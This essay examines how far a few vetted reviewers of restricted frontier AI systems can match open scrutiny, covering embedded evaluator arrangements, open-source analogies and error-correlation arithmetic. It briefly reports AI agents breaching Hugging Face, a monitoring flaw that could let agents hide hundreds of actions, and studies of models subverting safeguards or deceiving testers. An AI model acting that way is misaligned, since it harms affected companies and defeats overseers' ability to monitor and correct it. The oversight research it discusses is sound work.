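# Preserving epistemic diversity among overseers when AI access is restricted

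## Who may examine restricted AI systems

The companies that build the most capable AI models let outsiders examine some parts of those systems and withhold the rest. A reviewer is a person or organisation that examines an AI system or checks its developer's safety claims; "overseer", "evaluator", "assessor" and "auditor" mean much the same thing. Reviewers approved to see what the public may not make up a vetted pool. In 2026 these pools consist of a handful of organisations that send a few people each.

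Two old arguments favour wide scrutiny. Many examiners find more flaws than a few do, and people who think differently tend to miss different things. Both arguments apply best to things that anyone can inspect, such as published proofs and open-source software. It is less clear whether they apply to an AI system that only a few approved people may examine. That depends largely on what the developer withholds and what kind of question the reviewers must settle.

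### What developers withhold, and why

Developers usually guard a model's weights most closely. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run the model unobserved and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Some models are entirely out of reach of outsiders because the developer runs them only inside the company, either before a release or in place of one. Other restricted material includes training data, checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), logs from the systems that monitor for misbehaviour, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Some findings are themselves hazardous. For example, attackers can use a jailbreak, a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, as soon as it is published.

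Developers also restrict access to their staff, which matters because documents leave things out. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees show outside researchers their blind spots.

Developers restrict access to prevent misuse and theft and to protect trade secrets, and these reasons overlap. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds that some information would help malicious actors and that details of training and computing power are commercial secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It keeps the architecture of its models even from its most trusted reviewers, who may also work for other companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that proposes standards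 for outside verification of developers' safety claims, accepts that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. It adds that publishing more would not be enough, because interpreting these details takes expertise. The same fact can also be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, which has led to disputes and redactions, according to a person familiar with past dealings between reviewers and developers cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

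### Using a model and examining it

Much of the 2026 news about restricted access concerned permission to use a model, not permission to examine one. On 7 April Anthropic gave a group of technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model and still unreleased. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely and wanted to strengthen defences. Roughly 50 partners joined the programme, called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, reported that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws. Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations from 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200.

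A week later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class that passes some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to another model. The company reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. OpenAI was already running a similar two-tier system, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes.

Glasswing partners use Mythos to examine their own code, not to test whether it deceives its testers or whether Anthropic's safeguards would catch it if it did. A partner might notice misbehaviour by chance, but two hundred such users probably add little to the scrutiny of the model itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accordingly distinguishes between access for cyber defenders, for independent evaluators and for governments. An American executive order of early June provides for a voluntary government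 preview of models above a classified threshold. Under published legislation, the European Union's AI Office may evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts to do it.

Restricting who may use a system can also restrict who may examine it. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers. The directive would also have cut off any reviewer who was a foreign national, although it was not about review.

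### Who has permission to examine

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators often had a few days with a nearly finished model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that they commonly had 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed. A voluntary standard in the field describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. In July, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the three outside researchers who investigated had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones.

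After that incident the companies made further commitments to outside review. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so each company settles terms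 with its own reviewers.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms of access for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI models. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

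Anthropic's reviewers have one of three tiers of access. Those on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reviewers on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those on the top tier have the same publication rights, plus employee-like access.

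Under another term of the arrangement, the METR team works behind an information barrier. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, according to Clubic. The barrier protects secrets, but it also reduces the diversity of reviewers, because colleagues who might catch a mistake cannot check the work.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fullest description for the other two, METR and Goodfire, is in the newsletter thezvi, which quotes OpenAI at length.

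| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; a broader study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
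| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-on planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's limits are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on each request for further access, although Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but may publish nothing about it, so the public, which cannot test such a model itself, has no way of checking it. The unredacted findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

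Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are also limited. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. According to Von Arx, no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics also object that both companies picked their own reviewers.

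### What epistemic diversity is

Epistemic diversity means differences among reviewers in knowledge, methods, assumptions and values that lead them to notice or conclude different things. A biologist who reads a model's answers about pathogens will find different problems from an engineer who probes the monitoring software. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI on a similar idea, an assessment ecosystem "with diverse expertise and approaches". OpenAI's four assessors differ in method. For example, Goodfire studies the inside of the network, while METR looks for misbehaviour in records of what models did. They may differ less in their assumptions, since all four are research labs that already work on AI model safety, and none is an organisation from a field such as aviation safety or labour law.

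Demographic variety does not guarantee epistemic diversity. Two reviewers who differ in sex, age and nationality but trained in the same laboratory and run the same tests may well overlook the same fault.

Reviewers' errors are independent to the extent that one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. Even reviewers with very different knowledge can lack this independence. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. If a lawyer and a security engineer both relied on one such agent's summary of the logs, a bad summary would mislead them both, despite their different expertise.

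Freedom from conflicts of interest concerns an evaluator's motives. NPR pointed out that the consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models and also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. That relationship is a reason to wonder how candid Accenture will be, but it is little evidence of whether Accenture's staff would notice different things from METR's. Two charities that take no money from any developer could still share most of their blind spots.

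There are few different reviewers to choose from. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, expects that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. METR is on both Anthropic's list and OpenAI's, so adding the two lists together overstates the number of reviewers.

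### Finding flaws and judging risk

Reviewers do two jobs, and restriction affects each differently. One is finding flaws, where one reviewer's success is enough even if many others have found nothing, because others can check a flaw once someone has shown it. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

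Judging risk means weighing incomplete evidence and reaching an overall estimate. METR did this when it assessed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development, the use of AI to build further AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that includes five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. For a review of an earlier pilot report, METR also interviewed key employees. This evidence does not amount to a demonstration that anyone could repeat. Another competent reviewer with the same file might reach a different estimate, and neither could simply show the other to be wrong.

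A small pool of examiners misses flaws mostly because fewer people are looking, and someone who was excluded might have tried an approach that worked. Public release makes up for some of these lost attempts, because anyone can then test the model's behaviour, but outsiders still cannot reproduce a flaw in a monitoring system that only insiders can access.

Adding members of the public improves judgments of risk much less than adding reviewers with access, because the public lacks the evidence. Claude's users could not have written METR's review from what they see on their screens, no matter how many of them there are. The quality of the judgment depends on who has access and whether their errors are independent. If all the approved reviewers share a mistaken assumption, averaging their estimates won't correct it, and readers who see only a redacted report would struggle to notice it.

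People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some think only open access gives enough scrutiny, because nobody can tell in advance who will notice the decisive flaw. Others think a few reviewers, chosen for their skill and their differences, can do most of what a crowd would do with much less risk of leaks. Others want to give many more people access through channels that leave the weights with the developer. Some care less about the number of reviewers than about who appoints them, and insist that developers must not choose their own examiners.

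## The view that only open access gives enough scrutiny

The case for open access comes mostly from open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Its best-known statement is in Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* about how Linus Torvalds ran the development of the Linux operating system. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," Raymond wrote, and called this Linus's Law. He also put it more carefully in the same chapter, writing that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will pin down almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. In an early wording, the same person seemed to both find and understand the problem. Torvalds corrected this, saying that usually one person finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

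Raymond argues that having more users and co-developers helps because people differ. Each new user stresses the program in a different way, and each co-developer brings a different "analytical toolkit", so a bug that baffles the main developers may be easy for somebody else. Raymond also likened this to the finding that the average opinion of many observers is more reliable than the opinion of one picked at random. The comparison fits judgments of risk better than it fits finding bugs, because there is nothing to average when people look for bugs.

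Cryptographers have an older version of the argument. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals its design, so long as the key stays secret. This requires designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but it does not require them to publish it. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* goes further and argues that open evaluation of public algorithms is the better process, because it is very easy to make a small mistake that leaves a cipher weak.

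The analogy with AI is weak in one respect. A cipher's designers can publish the method and keep the key secret, but developers can't divide a model this way, because reviewers want to study the same weights that an attacker wants to run.

### Who argues for openness now

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in favour of models whose weights anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235. The letter argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour, identify vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Most of the letter is about competition and customers' control over their own systems, and many of the signatories build on open models or sell the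 computing power to run them. This is a reason to check the argument about scrutiny separately, but not to dismiss it.

The research institute Ai2 argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that researchers need a model's training data, code and checkpoints, as well as its weights, to test a developer's claims. It cites, for example, work by researchers at Arb Research and several universities, who used the data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 model to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is, an effect nobody could have traced from the model's answers alone.

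Other advocates want many more examiners but do not ask for general release. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, objected to Anthropic's choice of about fifty organisations for the first round of Project Glasswing. It argued that these organisations, however well chosen, "cannot substitute for the distributed expertise of the entire research community". That community includes people such as control-systems engineers and medical-device specialists, who know software that Anthropic's engineers do not. The essay is mainly about who may use Mythos, but the same reasoning applies to who may examine it.

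### The argument and its arithmetic

The view rests on four premises: each examiner has some chance of finding a given flaw, different examiners miss different flaws, people who find flaws report them, and someone then fixes them.

If each of n reviewers has chance p of finding a flaw, and their misses are independent, then all of them miss it with chance (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with chance 1 − (1 − p)^n.

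Suppose each reviewer has a 0.2 chance of finding an ordinary flaw, but only people with a particular background can recognise a second, unusual flaw. One reviewer in fifty has that background, and each of them has a 0.5 chance of finding the unusual flaw. A reviewer picked at random therefore has a 0.5 × 1/50, or 0.01, chance of finding it.

| Reviewers | Chance of finding the ordinary flaw | Chance of finding the unusual flaw |
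|---|---|---|
| Six, picked at random | 74% | 6% |
| Ten, picked at random | 89% | 10% |
| Ten, exactly one of whom has the rare background | 89% | 50% |
| Five hundred, picked at random | Almost 100% | 99% |

A panel of ten reviewers is good at finding the ordinary flaw, and expanding it to five hundred gains little. But about 82% of random panels of ten include nobody with the background needed to find the unusual flaw, so they will never find it, however long they work. Deeper access would not help much, because even if it guaranteed that a specialist would find the flaw, random panels of ten would still find it only 18% of the time.

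Ten reviewers who deliberately include one specialist are as good as 69 random ones at finding this flaw. But somebody has to know which background to include, and advocates of openness worry most about flaws nobody has thought of. Open access doesn't require anyone to know this in advance. This is the best argument for the view, and it doesn't depend on members of the public being especially skilled.

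The example's formula assumes that reviewers' misses are independent, so it overestimates how much a large group will find if its reviewers share training or tools.

### What restriction breaks

Restricting access most weakens the premise that examiners miss different flaws. People still differ, but the developer or a government chooses the reviewers in advance, and so decides which differences can affect the scrutiny. If the approved reviewers all lack some piece of knowledge, no volunteer can supply it.

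The effect on each examiner's chance of success is mixed. Embedded evaluators may find flaws in a developer's internal monitoring that an outsider would have no chance of finding, even if the weights were released. But a few people cannot read everything. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic admitted METR's team. Krell expects the team to use most of its capacity keeping up with the flow of internal documents and to leave some of them unreviewed. In the formula, p is zero for anything in the documents they don't review.

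Restrictions on use can also deprive investigators of tools. According to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, limits on Anthropic's model blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the July breach. Hugging Face's team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. GLM analysed the logs without refusing, and the team did not have to send the stolen passwords in them outside the company.

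Of the premises behind this view, the one about repairing faults is least affected by restricting access. A developer that keeps the weights can fix a fault once for every customer. However, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that with closed software, only one organisation can see and fix the code, so everyone depends on it to act.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies. Microsoft and its fellow signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This matters more for models than for ordinary software. A company running a faulty web server wants to install the patch, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old version.

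Dario Amodei made a related point three days later in a reply for Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter and denied ever having sought a ban on open weights, but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defences would take years. He wants mandatory tests before release to settle such questions for both open and closed models. If he is right about biology, wide scrutiny could reveal a dangerous ability that nobody can remove from the copies already in circulation.

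### Reporting, and the safe-harbour letter of 2024

Approved reviewers can report to the developer, even where they aren't allowed to publish. Researchers without approval have often had reason to keep quiet. In March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect them.

The letter concerned models that anyone with an account could already use, but whose terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied the letter, reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. Some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Connections to company staff seemed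 to help people get into official access programmes. These observations came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was.

The same paper has firmer evidence that outsiders find problems insiders have missed. After companies released their models, external researchers discovered that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could retrain a model through the company's own interface to remove its safeguards without being detected.

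The signatories asked companies to give a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also asked companies to let independent reviewers handle applications for access, so that companies would not select their own evaluators. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes both requests. In a companion post, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to research on model safety after seeing an early draft.

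Progress after that was slow. In October 2024 the US government refused to exempt AI research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The reason was partly good news. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Copyright Office refused because it considered that common methods, such as jailbreak prompts or opening a new account after a ban, do not violate that section. Other anti-hacking laws could still apply. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round of exemptions in June 2026.

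*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. The following January, HackerOne (2026), a security company that connects organisations with researchers who look for flaws, launched a standard safe harbour, but it binds only the organisations that adopt it. That month, *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended such protections, including one against account suspensions, and noted that developers could grant them by contract without waiting for legislation.

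By September 2026 the idea had narrowed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a safe harbour clause in the agreement between a developer and its evaluator, covering tests within an agreed scope. Such a clause could make approved reviewers more candid, but it would not help the people the 2024 letter was meant to protect, because they had no such agreement.

### Permission to look is not looking

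Critics of Linus's Law have long doubted that the many eyes it relies on exist. In 2010 Shawn Hernan, a program manager at Microsoft, argued that most people outside a project's core group lack the skill to debug it and that "the vast numbers of 'eyeballs' apparently do not exist". Slashdot's *Are All Bugs Shallow?* reproduces the passage.

Four years later Hernan had a much better example in Heartbleed, a flaw in the free software library OpenSSL, which websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 a German graduate student volunteering on the project contributed an update that omitted a check on the length of a message. A core developer reviewed the update and missed the mistake, which went out in a release in March 2012. Anyone who connected to an affected server could then read up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might contain passwords or keys. The flaw affected about 18% of the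 websites using HTTPS, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, and nobody reported it to OpenSSL until April 2014.

Thousands of large companies used OpenSSL without paying for it, and Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) says none of them took the time to review the code after its release. MIT Technology Review reported that the foundation behind the project employed one full-time developer and had received $2,000 in donations the previous year. Steve Marquess, who ran its finances, told Communications of the ACM that the adage about many eyes was valid but that the important word in it was "enough". The n in the formula counts people who look, and almost no one looked at this piece of code, although practically everyone was allowed to.

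The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known mainly for its security, is a different kind of failure. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer acknowledge incoming data in separate blocks. The code checked that the end of a block lay in the expected range but did not check the start. An attacker could crash the machine by placing the start so far outside that range that the arithmetic overflowed and two conditions that should never hold together both came out true.

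Claude Mythos Preview found this flaw in 2026, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They note that people audit this kind of software so often that almost all the trivial bugs have gone. So experts probably looked here and missed the flaw because it was very hard to see. Anthropic's team ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and also found several dozen other problems. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Making many attempts did help here, but a single model made them all, and the team had to direct each one at a different file to avoid finding the same bugs repeatedly.

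Defenders of openness can reply that neither case shows closed code doing any better. Coding Horror still expects publicly available code to get a better review than code that only a company's own ten programmers can see. Outsiders found Heartbleed, and none of them needed permission to look. According to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), Neel Mehta at Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a testing company, reported the flaw, and OpenSSL then fixed it very quickly. The examples are also biased, because an equally old mistake in secret code may remain unknown.

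AI strengthens this reply by making it much easier to search code for flaws. According to the April essay on Schneier's site, a security company, Aisle, reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller models that anyone can use. This was possible because the code was public. Repair has not become easier to the same extent. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found, partly because human experts checked the most serious reports before passing them on. Torvalds thought that finding a problem was harder than fixing it, but for software that AI can search, fixing may now be harder.

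The reply makes a good case that secrecy does not improve review, but a weaker one that only open access is enough. Marquess's own remedy for Heartbleed was to pay at least half a dozen people to work on OpenSSL full time, which is about the size of METR's team at Anthropic. OpenSSL could have had those people while keeping its code public, but a developer that fears what strangers would do with its weights cannot so easily combine full-time reviewers with open access.

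## The view that a few well-chosen reviewers can be enough

A developer that keeps its weights private can still hire or admit half a dozen reviewers, show them its internal records and let them work full time. People who think this could be enough care less about the number of reviewers than about what the reviewers can see and whether they make the same mistakes. If a thousand reviewers studied the same papers and run the same tests, the last few hundred will mostly repeat the others. So a few reviewers who make different mistakes and have deep access might provide most of the benefit of a crowd.

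METR and Redwood Research's three-week pilot at OpenAI is good evidence for the value of access. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the pilot's two researchers saw internal code and documentation, and one of the flaws they found could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this. Outsiders probably could not have found such flaws. But the pilot doesn't show that two people were enough, because nobody knows what they missed.

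### What evaluators asked for in September 2026

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they were asking for better terms for their own work.

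The letter asks every leading developer to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, covering a range of serious risks. It also asks developers to allow and encourage these organisations to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. The letter says the organisations should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. It also sets conditions on independence, transparency and retaliation, and cites an existing standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms.

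Publishing disagreements gives readers information that a joint verdict leaves out. If four organisations announce one agreed conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether all four reached it separately or three deferred to the fourth. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) make a broader argument, objecting that AI developers routinely remove disagreement by averaging or majority vote, which can discard the opinion of whoever knows most. They think this is harmful even when the question has an objectively right answer, though they consider only relevant disagreement worth keeping.

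The letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. It does not say that a small pool of reviewers is sufficient by itself, and its signatories would probably reject that claim.

OpenAI's November 2026 arrangements meet the request for several organisations better than the request for several opinions. METR's work on misaligned behaviour overlaps with Apollo Research's on subverted safeguards, but most other questions have only one assessor, so they will get no second opinion. Access also looks uneven. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

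### How many independent reviewers a group is worth

A short calculation shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose n reviewers each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a model would evade its developer's monitoring. Each estimate is the truth plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance, σ², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's error carries no information about another's, and if ρ is 1, all the reviewers make the same error.

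The variance of the sum of the n errors has n terms of σ², one for each reviewer, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m fully independent reviewers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ is above zero, m cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many reviewers join. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

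| Reviewers | Correlation between errors | Effective number | Ceiling for any number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5 |

Six reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.05 are worth almost as much as a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.2. This comparison favours the small group only because its errors are less correlated. At equal correlation the larger group is better, and a thousand reviewers at 0.05 are worth nearly twenty independent ones. The view therefore depends on a selector who is good at finding people who make different errors. Six friends from one research community might have a correlation nearer 0.5, which would make them worth fewer than two independent reviewers.

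No one seems to know what ρ is for the people who review advanced AI systems. Estimating it would take many judgments by the same reviewers on questions whose answers later became known, but risk reviewers write only a few reports a year, mostly about disasters that have not happened. A claim that some panel has a correlation of 0.05 would be a guess, though researchers can still look for obvious reasons the figure might be high, such as shared training or data sources.

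The formula applies to judging risk, not to finding flaws. It also assumes that reviewers are equally skilled and share no bias, because averaging cannot remove an error they all make.

Assuming that all reviewers are equally skilled leaves out the best argument for deep access. Suppose access to internal records halves a reviewer's typical error. Variance is the square of the typical error, so it falls to a quarter, and one reviewer with access is as precise as four independent reviewers without it. Six reviewers with access would then be worth about seven independent outsiders, even if their errors correlated at 0.5. Reviewers without access whose errors correlate at 0.2 could never be worth more than five, however many there were. The halving is only an assumption, but it suggests that a developer who gives a varied panel poor access loses more precision than the variety adds.

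In *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, Karge (2025) works out how much skill it is worth giving up for independence when a group votes on several options, one of which is correct. Each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader and otherwise decides alone. Karge counts a group as more diverse if its members copy the leader less often, and as more competent if, when deciding alone, they favour the correct option over a wrong one by a larger margin.

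Suppose voters copy the leader 20% of the time and have a margin of 50 percentage points. By Karge's threshold, cutting the copying to a little under 15% helps at least as much as raising the margin to 60 points. So a modest gain in independence can make up for a fairly large difference in skill. However, the threshold comes from a worst case in which the leader backs only wrong options, and copying a leader who is usually right does much less harm.

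### Whether diversity beats ability

Advocates of varied panels often cite a stronger result, a theorem in Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. People usually summarise the theorem as "diversity trumps ability".

The theorem is about a search for the best of many possible solutions. Each problem solver has a fixed method that starts from any solution, moves to one at least as good, and stops when it can find no further improvement. A group works as a relay, in which one member searches until stuck and another carries on from there, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem requires the following:

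- The problem is hard enough that no single solver always finds the best solution.
- Wherever a solver gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the population has a method that can improve on it.
- One method is better on average than every other.
- The group is large enough, and its members come at random from a very large pool.

Under these conditions, a random group will almost certainly outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individuals in the pool. If the pool is large enough, it contains many solvers who use the single best method. They fill the group of top performers, so everyone in that group gets stuck in the same spots. A large enough random group will include someone who can move on from each of those spots, so it reaches the best solution.

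Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which each solver used a few fixed step lengths to search a ring of 2,000 random values for the highest one. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers did slightly better on average than groups of the ten best.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She found mistakes in the theorem's statement and argued that the corrected version was trivial, because it compares copies of one solver with a group that is assumed to have everything it needs to reach the answer. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefit of randomness, not diversity. Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, thinks later work has adequately answered the objection about randomness. The objection about triviality seems right mathematically, but the theorem can still be a useful reminder that the six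 highest scorers on one test may all fail in the same place.

Other critics doubt that the "best" solvers in the simulation were experts. Duijf credits Holman and colleagues and Grim and colleagues with showing that these solvers do not succeed repeatedly. Their high scores on one random ring do little to predict their scores on the next, whereas a good security engineer usually remains good when the software changes. The critics' own simulations gave a more modest and more believable result than the slogan, with diverse groups still beating experts if the pool of ideas and methods was wide enough.

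The theorem also does not cover every kind of task. Duijf notes that John Weymark proved the model does not apply to yes-or-no questions, so the theorem does not help with the many risk reviews that end in one, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. In Duijf's own simulation with ten options, diverse and expert teams did equally well. The theorem fits better when reviewers improve an attack on a safeguard step by step, each starting where the last one gave up.

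When access is restricted, the condition about the pool matters most. Hong and Page's random group does well because, for every obstacle, the large population it is drawn from contains someone who can get past it. Vetting removes people from that population before anyone forms a panel. If approval requires a record in AI safety research, a particular nationality and the developer's trust, the only person who could get past some obstacle may be excluded, however carefully the panel is then chosen.

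A small panel may still need a large and varied list of candidates, because eligibility rules determine which kinds of knowledge can reach the panel. A developer could keep to six seats, to limit how many people learn its secrets, and still consider people from accident investigation or medicine. Evaluators currently come from a few dozen organisations worldwide, so widening eligibility might do more for diversity than giving those organisations more seats.

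### Why reviewers might work apart

A panel can start out varied and lose its variety as its members talk. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and later work. In his simulations, researchers choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better, and they begin with different opinions about the new one. In each round, each researcher tests the treatment they think is better, sees the results of those they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

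Only researchers who test a new treatment produce evidence about it. If early trials happen to go badly and everyone hears about them, all the researchers may give up on the treatment, and then no further trials can correct the mistake. When each researcher hears from only a few others, the bad news spreads more slowly, so some keep testing, and their later results can persuade the rest to try it again. Zollman found that less connected communities settled on the right answer more often but took longer.

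Zollman's medical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and were right. A panel of AI reviewers could make a similar mistake if one team's early test for hidden misbehaviour found nothing and the other teams heard this and moved on.

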